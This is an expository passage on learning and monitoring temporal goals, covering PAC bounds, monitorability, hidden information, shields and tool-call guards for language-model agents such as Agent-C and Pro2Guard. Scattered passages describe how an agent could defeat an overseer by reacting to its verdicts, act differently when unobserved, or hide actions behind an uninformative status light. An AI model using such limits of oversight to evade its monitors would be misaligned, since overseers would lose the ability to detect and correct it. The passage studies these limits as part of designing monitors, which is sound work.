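The same lower bound therefore applies to delivering eventually, avoiding the stairwell, recharging, docking for good and keeping up a delivery rate, even though these goals range from the first level to the third. The only break is between finite-horizon goals and everything above them, whereas we would expect the bound to rise from level to level if higher levels needed more experience.

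### Finite-horizon goals can still take a lot of samples

To prove the positive half of the theorem, Yang and colleagues turn the goal into an automaton that accepts or rejects every history within H steps. The learner tracks the automaton's state along with the building's and gets a reward of 1 if the automaton accepts. An existing algorithm for finite-horizon rewards then finds a near-optimal policy. The number of samples is polynomial in H and in the size of the building, but the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The number of combined states is the number of automaton states times the number of building states.

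Longer horizons can also require many more episodes. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the best possible worst-case rate for finite-horizon rewards is of order SAH³/ε² episodes, with S states, A actions and horizon H. A horizon ten times as long can therefore take a thousand times as many episodes. Unlike "be docked at step one million", the goal "eventually deliver" isn't PAC-learnable, but in a lobby where p is 0.1, 22 presses are enough to learn it with δ = 0.05. A goal is PAC-learnable if a guarantee exists for all buildings, so PAC-learnability is a poor guide to how long learning takes in one of them.

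### The experiment

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the algorithms of the time behaved as the theorem predicts. They built 15 algorithms by combining five ways of turning an LTL goal into rewards, published between 2014 and 2020, with three standard learning rules (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA). One task was the lobby, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. The other was a small grid in which the robot sometimes got stuck for a step and some cells trapped it permanently.

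For each setting, Yang and colleagues repeated the training until they could estimate, to within a standard deviation of 0.01, how often the algorithm learned a policy within ε = 0.1 of optimal. They recorded how many samples it took for the algorithm to succeed 90% of the time. The number rose steeply as p fell, and the other algorithms and the grid gave similar results. They call the growth exponential, but because they reduced p by a constant factor each time, growth in proportion to 1/p would look the same.

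The experiment showed that methods in use at the time already ran into the problem on a three-state task. It couldn't have proved the theorem, because an untested algorithm might have done better. But the bound holds for every algorithm, so newer methods can't avoid the problem.

### Continuous scores are learnable

Researchers have long known that discounted sums are PAC-learnable, even though they depend on infinitely many steps. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang and colleagues explain this by proving that every uniformly continuous score is PAC-learnable if the number of samples need not be polynomial.

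The proof cuts histories short. Given ε, choose a horizon H such that any two histories that agree for H steps have scores within ε/3 of each other. Replace each history's score with that of an artificial history, which copies the first H steps and then repeats one fixed state and action forever. This changes no score by more than ε/3. The new score depends only on the first H steps, so a finite-horizon algorithm can find a policy within ε/3 of optimal for it. Returning to the original score costs at most ε/3 for the learned policy and ε/3 for the best policy, so the total error is at most ε. (The paper sets each error to ε/2, which is slightly too much, but the theorem is unaffected.)

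The finite-horizon algorithm requires a reward that depends on the current state, so the proof treats each partial history as a separate state. With 10 states, 4 actions and the 917-step horizon that a discount factor of 0.99 can require, the number of new states has about 1,470 digits. The number only has to be finite for the theorem to hold, but it is far too large for the algorithm to be practical. For discounted sums, better algorithms keep the original states.

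The theorem also has a version for computable scores. A score is computable if a program can read the history step by step and print the score to any requested accuracy. The program must print each approximation after reading finitely many steps, so every computable score is continuous. We can find the horizon automatically by running the program on every sequence of length 1, then length 2 and so on, until we reach a length at which it never tries to read past the end. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that three objectives from earlier papers are PAC-learnable, including a variant of LTL in which "eventually" and "always" expire with a fixed probability at each step.

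A goal can be learnable without being continuous, though. Suppose that at each step the robot either stays silent or beeps, and only one history is a failure: one silence, a beep, two silences, a beep, three silences, a beep and so on. This goal is open but not closed, since no finite part of the pattern makes failure certain. Yang and colleagues argue that every policy succeeds with probability one, because a process with finitely many states can't produce the pattern. Their argument overlooks policies with memory, since a robot that counts can produce the pattern. But every positional policy does succeed with probability one, so the learner can output any of them without taking samples. Thus some goals that aren't omega-regular are learnable despite having no finite horizon.

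### Assuming more about the building

The impossibility proof depends on p being arbitrarily small. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer et al., 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a coin that has only ever landed tails. Repeated tossing eventually gives heads with probability one if the chance of heads is positive, but never if that chance is zero. Similarly, a robot that has pushed a jammed door a thousand times can't rule out that the door sometimes opens. If it knows that every possible event has probability at least 0.01, it can stop pushing, because the probability that a door that could open would stay shut for a thousand pushes is at most about 0.00004.

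If the minimum transition probability is known, all omega-regular goals become learnable, because enough samples reveal which transitions are possible, and the remaining errors in the estimated probabilities have a limited effect. In 2014, Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues gave an algorithm for reachability goals that uses this assumption, but Kueffner and colleagues note that it needs an astronomical number of samples even on toy examples.

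Knowing only which transitions are possible isn't enough to give a bound in advance. Suppose both buttons can bring either lift, and the chance that any lift comes is still p. When a lift comes, it is the right one nine times out of ten with the good button and one time out of ten with the bad button. The two buildings then have the same possible transitions, but the earlier argument still works for ε below 0.4 and gives the same bound. The learner can keep going until its estimates are precise enough, but nobody can say beforehand how long that will take.

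A known minimum probability doesn't help with the delivery-rate goal either. Suppose the robot has to choose permanently between two floors. On floor A, a fair coin decides whether it will deliver at every step or never. On floor B, it delivers at each step with probability r, which is either exactly 1/100 or slightly less. By the law of large numbers, floor B meets the goal with probability one if r is 1/100 and with probability zero otherwise. The learner therefore has to tell the two cases apart, which takes more and more samples as the difference shrinks, even though no transition is rare.

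The upper-average version of the goal fails in the same way, because on floor B the upper and lower averages are equal with probability one. That version is G-delta, and so is recharging infinitely often, which is learnable when a minimum probability is known. Two goals at the same level can therefore differ in whether they can be learned. In this case, a finite automaton recognises the recharging goal but not the upper-average one.

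### Does recharging take more samples than delivering?

Knowing a bound on waiting times can replace knowing the minimum probability. In 2024 Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi published a PAC algorithm for all omega-regular goals. Its extra input is a time T, roughly how long the robot needs to settle into its long-run behaviour. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) puts the total number of samples at order |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In the lobby, T is of order 1/p, so knowing T rules out very small values of p.

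Wagner and colleagues find that a G-delta goal can take more samples to learn than an open one. They assume a known bound B on the expected number of steps before the robot reaches states that it will keep revisiting, whichever positional policy it follows. Learning to eventually reach a target, an open goal, then takes about B/ε² samples for each pair of state and action. Learning to visit it infinitely often, a G-delta goal, takes about 1/p + B/ε², where p is a lower bound on the positive probabilities of transitions inside regions where the robot can stay forever. They prove that both rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors. If B is 100 and ε is 0.1, then B/ε² is 10,000. The 1/p term adds another 10,000 when p is 0.0001, and a million when p is a millionth.

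Much of the apparent extra difficulty of learning to recharge, compared with learning to deliver, comes from what B measures. Suppose a corridor leads to a charger behind a door that opens with an unknown probability β on each attempt, and the robot returns to the corridor after charging. If the goal is to charge infinitely often, the corridor is already part of the robot's final loop, so B is small however rarely the door opens. The learner still needs about 1/β samples to find out whether it ever opens. If the goal is to charge once, the robot reaches its final state only after charging, so the wait at the door counts towards B, which is at least 1/β. Charging once therefore isn't easier to learn in this corridor. The gap is between two families of problems with the same bound on B, and that bound rules out more buildings for the open goal.

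### Stopping when the estimates are good enough

When the possible transitions are known, the usual method is to collect samples, put a confidence interval around each transition probability, and compute upper and lower bounds on the best chance of success. If the bounds are too far apart, the learner collects more samples and recalculates. Kueffner and colleagues found that most published versions of this method mistakenly use the full error allowance δ in every round, as if it were the only one. A 95% interval is reliable at a sample size chosen in advance, but a learner that keeps checking until the interval looks narrow enough has many chances to be wrong. For the usual kinds of interval and a small enough δ, there are transition probabilities for which the intervals are almost certain to be wrong at some sample size.

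Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner can then stop at any time. With the best constructions, the width after t samples shrinks like √(log log t / t) instead of √(1/t), and log log t is still below 3 after a million samples. Their tool needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best. The experiments cover goals of reaching a target, and Kueffner and colleagues expect the method to carry over to other goals if there is a suitable way to compute the bounds.

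Another option is to bound the learner's regret, its total loss while learning, compared with the best policy. Steier describes a result by Christoph Dann, Tor Lattimore and Emma Brunskill for finite-horizon rewards. If a learner limits the number of poor episodes for every ε at once, its regret is also bounded.

Regret is less informative for goals without a horizon. Suppose an episode in the lobby lasts until a lift comes. The robot learns which building it is in during the first episode, so it loses at most one delivery, however small p is, but each episode takes about 1/p presses. For recharging, we can never tell from an episode whether the robot has met the goal, so we can't count failed episodes.

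### Learning forever, and learning without a second chance

All omega-regular goals are learnable if we don't require a bound on the number of samples. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) translates the goal into a long-run average reward, then solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the allowed error is 1/k and the allowed probability of failure is 1/k². The expected number of failed rounds is therefore at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability one only finitely many rounds fail. Once the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the error is small enough, a nearly optimal policy for the discounted problem is exactly optimal for the average reward, and therefore for the goal.

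Le and colleagues prove that from some round on, every policy the algorithm outputs is optimal. The learner can't detect when it has reached that round, because it might still discover a rare transition that changes which policy is optimal. The theorem therefore gives no assurance to someone who has to decide today whether to deploy the robot in a hospital. It does, however, apply to recharging, docking permanently and far more complicated parity goals.

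These methods all let the learner return to the start. Kazemi and colleagues instead study a robot that is never reset, in a building where it can always get from any state to any other. They restrict the goals to those that stay satisfied when any finite beginning is added to a history that satisfies them, and show how to learn these goals with a method that is certain to converge. Such goals include "eventually deliver", "recharge infinitely often" and "dock for good", but not "never enter the stairwell" or "be docked at step 100".

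Without resets, a goal at a lower level can even be harder to satisfy than one at a higher level. Suppose one of two buttons starts the charger and the robot doesn't know which. The robot can be certain of pressing the right button infinitely often if it alternates between the two. But if its goal is to press the right button at the first step, it has only one attempt and can do no better than guess. This finite-horizon goal is PAC-learnable only because the definition of PAC learning lets the learner practise before the attempt that counts.

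### Learning what the goal is

So far the learner has known the goal but not the building. A robot might also have to learn the goal, either by asking a teacher or from examples of successful and failed histories.

In 1987 Dana Angluin showed how to learn a finite automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. The learner can ask whether a sequence is acceptable, or it can propose an automaton. The teacher answers a proposal by agreeing or by giving a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly. Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli adapted this method to infinite histories in the 1990s. Their learner asks about histories that end in a loop, such as "accept a parcel, then idle forever", because these have a finite description.

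Take the goal "accept no parcel, or eventually deliver one". The learner might collect these answers:

| Partial history | Then idle forever | Then accept a parcel and idle forever |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Success | Failure |
| Accept | Failure | Failure |
| Accept, deliver | Success | Success |

No two rows are the same, so the automaton needs at least three states, and three are enough for this goal. Whether a history succeeds depends on the state it finally stays in. When the teacher rejects a proposed automaton, the learner uses the counterexample to add rows or columns. Maler and Pnueli proved that this works for all omega-regular goals that are both F-sigma and G-delta.

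This method doesn't work for the goal of recharging infinitely often. The same continuations succeed whatever the robot has done so far, so all the rows are identical and the learner builds an automaton with one state. Every infinite history visits that state infinitely often, so the automaton can't be used to distinguish success from failure.

Angluin and Dana Fisman solved this problem in 2014 by having the learner build two kinds of automata instead. One automaton reads the beginning of a history. For each of its states, another automaton reads the loop that follows and decides whether repeating it forever would satisfy the goal. For recharging, the first automaton has one state, so there is only one loop automaton. Its two states record whether the loop contains a charge. This method can learn any omega-regular goal, because two such goals are the same if they agree on every history that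 ends in a repeating loop.

Maler and Pnueli's limit therefore came from their representation of goals. Even with that representation, a goal's level isn't an exact guide to whether it can be learned. Suppose the robot can flip a light switch at each step, the light starts off, and the goal is for the light to be off infinitely often. If the labels record only the flips, this goal is G-delta but not F-sigma, like recharging. But the successful continuations after an even number of flips differ from those after an odd number, so the table separates the two cases. The resulting two-state automaton tracks whether the light is on, which is all this goal requires.

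If the learner only gets random histories marked "success" or "failure", we can bound the number it needs by counting the possible automata. If there are M automata and the learner picks any one that fits (ln M + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its choice will misclassify at most a fraction ε of new histories. With ten states and four labels, there are 10⁴⁰ ways to choose the transitions. For parity goals with two numbers, there are 2¹⁰ ways to number the states, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the learner needs at most 1,021 examples. With four numbers, which allow goals above the second level, it needs at most 1,090.

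Finding an automaton that fits the examples can be much harder than collecting them. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that a polynomial-time method for learning finite automata from random examples would break the RSA cryptosystem. Their hard examples are sequences of a fixed length, so the problem arises even for finite-horizon goals.

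## What an overseer can tell or enforce from a partial history

Henzinger and colleagues state that a goal's level in the Borel hierarchy indicates how hard it is to verify. This is right in one respect for an overseer who watches a history grow one step at a time, because the level determines how firm a verdict the overseer can reach. The theory comes from the philosophy of science, where a scientist judges a hypothesis from a growing list of observations, as the overseer judges a goal from a growing history.

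### Verdicts that may change

If a goal is open, an overseer can eventually confirm every success, and if it is closed, an overseer can eventually detect every failure. Other goals need a weaker standard. Suppose the overseer gives a verdict after every step and may change it later. These rules work for the robot's goals:

- **Never enter the stairwell.** Answer "success" until the robot enters the stairwell, and "failure" from then on.
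- **Accept no parcel, or eventually deliver one.** Answer "success" at first, "failure" once the robot accepts a parcel, and "success" again once it delivers one.
- **Dock for good.** Answer "success" whenever the robot is docked and "failure" whenever it isn't. The verdict settles on "success" if the robot docks for good, and otherwise it never does.
- **Recharge infinitely often.** Answer "success" only at steps when the robot is charging. The verdict settles on "failure" if the robot eventually stops charging for good, and otherwise it never does.
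- **Keep up the delivery rate.** Report a number instead, namely the average rate so far divided by the required rate, or 1 if that is smaller. The number tends to 1 exactly when the robot meets the goal.

*Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (Schulte and Juhl, 1996) presents the general theorem for two-sided verdicts, by the philosopher Kevin Kelly. Some rule settles on the right verdict in every history if and only if the goal is both F-sigma and G-delta. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) gives the one-sided version. A rule can settle on "success" in exactly the successful histories if and only if the goal is F-sigma. By symmetry, a rule can settle on "failure" in exactly the failing histories only if the goal is G-delta. Kelly also showed that a number can tend to 1 in exactly the successful histories if and only if the goal is Π⁰₃.

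The number of times the overseer's verdict changes can be unbounded even when the verdict always settles. An earlier goal required the robot to wait n steps before its first delivery, then make an odd number of further deliveries, no more than n. The verdict may change with every further delivery, up to n + 1 times, and nobody knows n until the first delivery.

No rule always settles on the right verdict about whether a robot docks for good, because the robot could react to the overseer's verdicts. Suppose it stays docked until the overseer answers "success", then leaves and stays away until the overseer answers "failure", then returns, and so on. If the overseer ever stops changing the verdict, the robot stays where it is and the verdict is wrong. Otherwise the verdict never settles. Schulte and Juhl give this argument about the hypothesis that there are only finitely many kinds of elementary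 particle, with a demon who controls the discoveries. The robot doesn't have to be malicious, since the rule fails if such a history is merely possible.

Even when the verdict settles, the overseer may never know it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. An overseer who has answered "success" about the stairwell for ten years may be right, but the robot could still fall tomorrow.

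Background knowledge can make a goal easier to judge. The encyclopedia describes an ornithologist who knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite sample refutes either hypothesis, but an ornithologist who goes with the clear majority so far eventually settles on the right one. Similarly, if the overseer knows that the robot will either dock for good or leave the dock for good, judging by its current position eventually gives the right verdict. Given this knowledge, docking for good is both F-sigma and G-delta among the histories that remain possible.

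These theorems take every possible history into account, however unlikely. Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, objected to this approach, describing it as the "extravagant thesis" that computability should replace probability as the central concept of scientific inference. Probabilities make a large difference for the robot. Suppose the building has finitely many states and the overseer knows which transitions are possible and which positional policy the robot follows. With probability one, the robot ends up in a region that it never leaves, and it visits every state there infinitely often. Once the robot enters this region, the overseer can tell whether it will recharge infinitely often by checking whether the region contains a charger, with zero probability of being wrong.

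The same method works for every omega-regular goal if the overseer also tracks the state of a deterministic automaton for that goal. But an overseer who knows the robot's policy has little need to watch the robot. The worst-case theorems apply to an overseer who doesn't know what the robot will do.

### Monitorable goals

An overseer deciding whether to shut down a robot may want a final verdict on whether it will achieve its goal. In 2006, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks proposed that waiting for such a verdict makes sense if the goal is monitorable, meaning that every partial history has an extension that settles success or failure. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, calls a partial history good if it guarantees success and bad if it guarantees failure.

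Volker Diekert and Martin Leucker put this definition in topological terms in 2014. A history is in the boundary of a goal if none of its partial histories settles whether it succeeds. A goal is monitorable if its boundary has empty interior, meaning that the boundary never contains all the continuations of a partial history. If it did, no extension of that partial history could settle whether the goal is met. Kelly divides the boundary into successes that observation never confirms, which illustrate Hume's problem of induction, and failures that observation never reveals, which illustrate a problem for Popper's account of science.

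Recharging infinitely often is not monitorable, because every history is in its boundary. The same is true of docking permanently and of maintaining a delivery rate. Bauer gives another example, the requirement that every request eventually receive an answer. If the robot must charge at the first step and infinitely often after that, a monitor can report failure if the robot doesn't charge at the first step, but if it does, the monitor can never report anything.

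Recharging infinitely often is not even a countable union of monitorable goals, a result that *Adventures in Monitorability* (2019) credits to Diekert and Leucker. Suppose it were the union of monitorable goals M₁, M₂ and so on. No partial history guarantees any Mₙ, since it would then guarantee recharging infinitely often, which no partial history can do. Because each Mₙ is monitorable, we can therefore extend any partial history until it rules out Mₙ. We extend the history to rule out M₁, let the robot charge, then do the same for M₂ and each later goal in turn. The resulting history recharges infinitely often but belongs to none of the Mₙ, contradicting the assumption. Docking for good, by contrast, is a countable union of closed goals, and closed goals are monitorable.

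Any goal at a low enough level is monitorable. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) points out that every goal that is both G-delta and F-sigma has a boundary with empty interior. Suppose such a goal had a partial history u with no extension that settles it. The goal is an intersection of open goals O₁, O₂, …, and its complement is an intersection of open goals U₁, U₂, …. Since u can still lead to success, we can extend it until it guarantees O₁. The extended history can still lead to failure, so we can extend it again until it guarantees U₁. We can repeat these two steps for O₂ and U₂, and so on. The resulting infinite history is in every Oₙ and every Uₙ, so it both succeeds and fails, which is impossible.

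Monitorable goals can still be arbitrarily complex, as Camerlo and Dagnino (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Being Monitorable*. Suppose the robot has an emergency stop button that it can press at any step. Take any condition, however complicated, and let the goal be to meet that condition and never press the button. After any partial history, the robot could press the button next and make failure certain, so the goal is monitorable. This construction works with the delivery-rate condition and even with the earlier goal, built with the axiom of choice, for which neither side has a winning strategy.

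| Goal | Level | Can a partial history confirm it? | Can a partial history refute it? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually deliver | Open | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deliver, and stay out of the stairwell until then | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never enter the stairwell | Closed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recharge infinitely often | G-delta | No | No | No |
| Recharge infinitely often and never press the button | G-delta | No | Yes | Yes |
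| Keep up the delivery rate | Π⁰₃ | No | No | No |
| Keep up the delivery rate and never press the button | Π⁰₃ | No | Yes | Yes |

Goals at the same level can therefore differ in whether a final verdict stays possible, and some third-level goals are monitorable while some second-level goals are not. Whether a goal is monitorable can always be determined from the interior of its boundary, but it can be determined from the goal's level only if the goal is both F-sigma and G-delta.

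### What a monitor leaves out

Monitorability is a weak requirement. The monitor for the delivery rate and the button only has to watch the button, so it gives no information about deliveries. Diekert and colleagues give the example of text in a 7-bit encoding, where 33 of the characters are non-printable. A monitor could watch for just one of these characters without checking the rest of the syntax.

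Their definition also lets a monitor miss failures that are already certain. Suppose the robot has to stay silent for 1,000 steps, beep once, stay silent for a step, and never beep twice in a row. An automaton that recognises this goal needs more than 1,000 states, but a three-state monitor that raises an alarm only after two beeps in a row meets the definition. If the robot beeps once at step 5, it has already failed, but this monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

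Another limitation is that some monitorable goals allow only one of the two verdicts. For example, a monitor can never report a violation of "eventually deliver", because a late delivery always remains possible. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides monitorable goals into those that observation can only confirm, those it can only refute, and those for which both verdicts are possible. Their tool, Monic, classifies LTL formulas in this way, and they tested it on 97 standard patterns.

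This classification can reveal mistakes in a specification. Suppose the owner wants a rule that if a robot starts with a parcel, it must stay in the office until it has scanned that parcel, but accidentally puts "always" in front of the formula. Scanning the parcel before leaving confirms the intended rule, and leaving first refutes it. The accidental rule applies to every later parcel too, so no partial history can confirm it. Both formulas are monitorable, so the original definition doesn't distinguish them.

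A monitor that reports whenever success or failure is certain must track what the robot still needs to do. Amjad and colleagues study formula progression, which rewrites an LTL formula after each step. For "not *stairwell* until *delivered*", the remaining formula becomes "true" if the robot delivers and "false" if it enters the stairwell first. If neither happens, the formula stays the same.

The method provably gives the right verdict after every partial history, provided the monitor detects whenever the remaining formula is true of all histories or of none. Detecting this can take a lot of computation. "Charge at the next step, or don't charge at the next step" is always true, but a monitor that simplifies each part separately won't detect that until after the next step. Repeated rewriting can also make formulas exponentially longer.

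It may be hard even to determine whether a goal is monitorable. The problem is PSPACE-complete when the goal is given as a nondeterministic automaton. When it is given as an LTL formula, Diekert and colleagues list the complexity as open. Bauer argued that this case is also PSPACE-complete, but the argument relies on the claim that polynomial space is enough to check whether an LTL formula describes a dense goal. Diekert and colleagues report that this check is EXPSPACE-complete, which rules out that step.

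### Failures that no program can recognise

The topological definitions assume an overseer who recognises every partial history that makes failure certain. Suppose the robot can upload programs to the building's server, and its goal is never to upload a program that would run forever. Because whether a program stops is a mathematical fact, failure is certain as soon as the robot uploads one that doesn't, so the goal is closed.

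But no monitoring program can raise an alarm after every bad upload without ever raising a false one. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any given program stops. We would run the program while showing the monitor a history in which the robot uploads that program and then idles. Eventually either the program would stop or the alarm would go off. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine whether every given program stops.

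Now suppose the uploaded programs control the ventilation, and the robot must never upload one that would stop. This goal is also closed, and a monitor can run a copy of each program and raise an alarm if the copy stops. Every failure eventually causes an alarm, but no algorithm can calculate how long the overseer must wait before the absence of an alarm shows that none of the programs uploaded so far will stop. Henzinger and colleagues note that an early definition of monitorability covered the closed goals whose bad partial histories a program can list. The ventilation goal meets this definition, but the first upload goal doesn't.

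Requiring a monitor to react at once can also be a mistake. Schulte and Juhl describe a hypothesis that some program eventually declares false if and only if it is false. But no program that must reject the hypothesis as soon as the evidence refutes it can settle on the right verdict, even in the limit. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule has to meet this requirement, because it gives a refuted hypothesis probability zero. *The Computable Testability of Theories* concludes that even highly idealized Bayesian agents can't match the reliability of some computable methods.

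None of this affects omega-regular goals, since a finite automaton can recognise all their good and bad partial histories. For other goals, the Borel level doesn't determine whether a monitor is possible, because it doesn't depend on what is computable.

### Hidden information

So far the overseer has seen everything that bears on the goal. Suppose instead that the robot can crack a parcel without the overseer seeing it, and the overseer sees only a status light. "Never crack a parcel" is closed, but whether anyone can detect a failure depends on the light. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives examples that correspond to three kinds of light:

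- The light is always green. The overseer can never detect a crack.
- The light turns red two steps after a crack. The overseer detects every crack within two steps.
- The light always turns red eventually after a crack, but may take any number of steps. The overseer detects every crack, but with no limit on the delay.

The unlimited delay is possible only because the set of possible histories isn't closed. Consider a sequence of histories in which the robot cracks a parcel at step 10 and the light turns red later in each history than in the one before. These histories converge to one in which the light never turns red, which the system rules out. A crack at any given step has a longest possible delay if there are finitely many labels, the set of possible histories is closed, and every crack is eventually detectable.

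Hiding labels can also raise a goal's level. The overseer can't rule out success as long as some successful history fits the visible labels. The visible histories for which this holds form the goal's projection. With finitely many labels, the projection of an open, closed or F-sigma goal stays in the same class, but the projection of a G-delta goal may not even be Borel.

Suppose a public log records each request and which earlier request it follows up. The robot secretly marks some requests as they arrive, and its goal is to mark infinitely many, each following up the one it marked before. This goal is G-delta because it combines a closed condition with an "infinitely often" condition. An overseer who sees only the log can't rule out success if the log contains an endless chain of follow-ups. Like the earlier goal of having no such chain, this condition isn't Borel. Hiding one bit per step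 therefore raises the complexity from the second level of the Borel hierarchy to above the entire hierarchy.

Omega-regular goals stay omega-regular when some labels are hidden, because a nondeterministic automaton can guess the hidden labels while it reads the visible ones. We can then make the automaton deterministic, though it may become exponentially larger. Hiding labels therefore can't move an omega-regular goal out of Δ⁰₃, but the overseer may be unable to tell success from failure, as with the light that is always green.

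The overseer's feed may also be unreliable. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) mentions that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and it models feeds that lose, swap, repeat or corrupt reports. If a feed only loses reports, an alarm about the stairwell is still reliable, but the absence of an alarm no longer shows that the robot has stayed out. If the feed swaps two reports, a robot that delivered a parcel and then entered the stairwell may appear to have entered the stairwell first. A finite number of mistakes can't change whether the feed shows the robot recharging infinitely often. The G-delta goal is more robust than the open and closed ones in this respect, but only because finite evidence never settles it.

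### Requirements on more than one history

Some requirements are not goals at any level. Suppose the owner wants the robot to behave the same way whether or not anyone is observing it. In the simplest case, the robot finds out at the start whether anyone is, and then either beeps forever or stays silent forever, so there are four possible histories.

A robot that always beeps meets the requirement, and so does one that is always silent. Together they can produce all four histories, which would all have to count as successes if the requirement were a goal. But then a robot that beeps only when observed would also meet the goal, so no set of successful histories can express what the owner wants.

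Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the name "hyperproperties" for requirements on the whole set of histories that a system can produce. One example is the requirement that a robot act the same way whether or not anyone is observing it. To refute it, the overseer needs two partial histories in which the robot received the same information, apart from whether it was being observed, but acted differently. One of them must come from a run in which the robot believed it was unobserved. A single history isn't enough, even if it is infinite. In Clarkson and Schneider's topology on sets of histories, the requirements that finitely many partial histories can refute are closed. We can therefore rank hyperproperties too, using this topology instead of the levels used for goals.

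If the robot acts randomly, a difference between two runs doesn't prove that it behaves differently when observed, so the overseer needs statistics. Genin and Kelly extend the theory to this case by ranking hypotheses about probabilities. A hypothesis is statistically verifiable if, for every α > 0, there is a sequence of tests that wrongly confirms it with probability at most α at each sample size and, if it is true, is increasingly likely to confirm it as the sample grows. They prove that, under mild conditions, the statistically verifiable hypotheses are those that are open in the weak topology, a standard topology on probability distributions.

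For example, "the robot delivers within 100 steps with probability more than 95%" is verifiable. If the true probability were 95% or less, the chance of 90 independent successes in a row would be at most 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1%. By contrast, Genin and Kelly note that tests can refute, but not verify, the hypothesis that a coin comes up heads with a probability of exactly one half. The same is true of the claim that the robot beeps with exactly the same probability whether or not anyone is watching. However many runs the overseer collects, they would still be consistent with a small enough difference between the two probabilities.

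### Stopping the robot

An overseer who can intervene can act before a failure. In 2000 Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program and halt it before it takes a forbidden step. Such a monitor allows exactly the infinite histories that have no partial history at which it intervenes. These form a closed set, so a halting monitor can enforce only closed goals.

The monitor can't enforce all of these goals. For the ventilation goal, it would have to decide before allowing the upload whether a program ever stops. It can't enforce even "deliver by step 500", which has a finite horizon, because time keeps passing after the robot is halted. Halting the robot to keep it from breaking one rule may also break another, such as a rule about keeping fire exits clear if the robot stops in a doorway.

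Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can also hold actions back, release them later or insert new ones. Suppose the robot orders supplies, and the goal is that its account is fully paid up infinitely often. An edit automaton can hold back each order until the robot pays for it, then release the order and payment together. If the robot always pays eventually, all its orders go through, but with a delay. If it stops paying, suppliers see only the orders it has paid for.

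This goal is G-delta. In general, an edit automaton can release what it has held back whenever the sequence so far passes a finite test. It can therefore enforce goals that require infinitely many partial histories to pass, as long as a program can run the test and it is acceptable for the released sequence to end after a pass. This works for orders, payments and emails, but not for walking, since the robot can't continue down a corridor while the automaton holds back its earlier steps. To make the robot recharge, the monitor would have to insert a trip to the charger, and to guarantee that this works, it needs a winning strategy for the recharging game.

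### Shields

A monitor that acts only when the next step makes failure certain may intervene too late. Suppose a landing beside the stairwell is sometimes so slippery that the robot slides down the stairs. Stepping onto the landing doesn't make failure certain, so the monitor allows it. But once the robot is there, it can't prevent a slide, so an overseer who wants a guarantee must keep it off the landing.

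A shield can enforce a closed goal on a robot that is still learning. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). They treat the goal and a rough model of the environment as a game, and compute the states from which the environment can force a failure (the attractor from the earlier synthesis algorithm). At every step, the shield either lets the learner choose freely among the actions that stay outside this set or replaces a chosen action that doesn't. The learner can explore without violating the goal, provided the model includes everything the environment might do.

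A shield for a closed goal can allow every action that keeps the robot in states from which it can guarantee the goal, because the robot never fails while it stays in them. Staying in such states isn't enough for an open goal. In the earlier graph with the desk, a robot that always moves from A to B may stay in such states forever without delivering, so a shield for delivery must also make sure that the robot gets closer to the desk.

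Adding a deadline solves this problem, because "deliver within 500 steps" is closed. The shield counts the remaining steps and lets the robot wander until it has just enough time left to guarantee delivery. But this goal is stricter than the original, and the robot may be unable to guarantee any deadline in a building where it would probably deliver eventually.

### Monitors for language-model agents

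Temporal rules for language-model agents are often closed as well. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath et al., 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. For example, an agent must authenticate a user before it reads the user's data. This rule is closed because a single premature read violates it permanently. While the model is generating a call, a solver checks whether the call would break a rule given the calls so far. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate a compliant call instead.

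Pro2Guard, which Haoyu Wang and colleagues also published in 2025, intervenes earlier, when the estimated probability that an agent will reach an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. It estimates this probability from records of past runs. "Never reach an unsafe state" is again a closed goal. Unlike a shield, Pro2Guard isn't designed for the worst-case environment, so it can allow slightly risky actions, but its protection depends on how well past runs represent new ones.

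Schneider's argument applies to any guard that only allows or blocks each call based on the calls before it. The infinite histories such a guard allows form a closed set, whatever language its rules are written in. The guard can stop an agent from issuing a refund without approval, but it can't ensure that a customer who is owed a refund ever gets one.

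## Translating a goal into rewards

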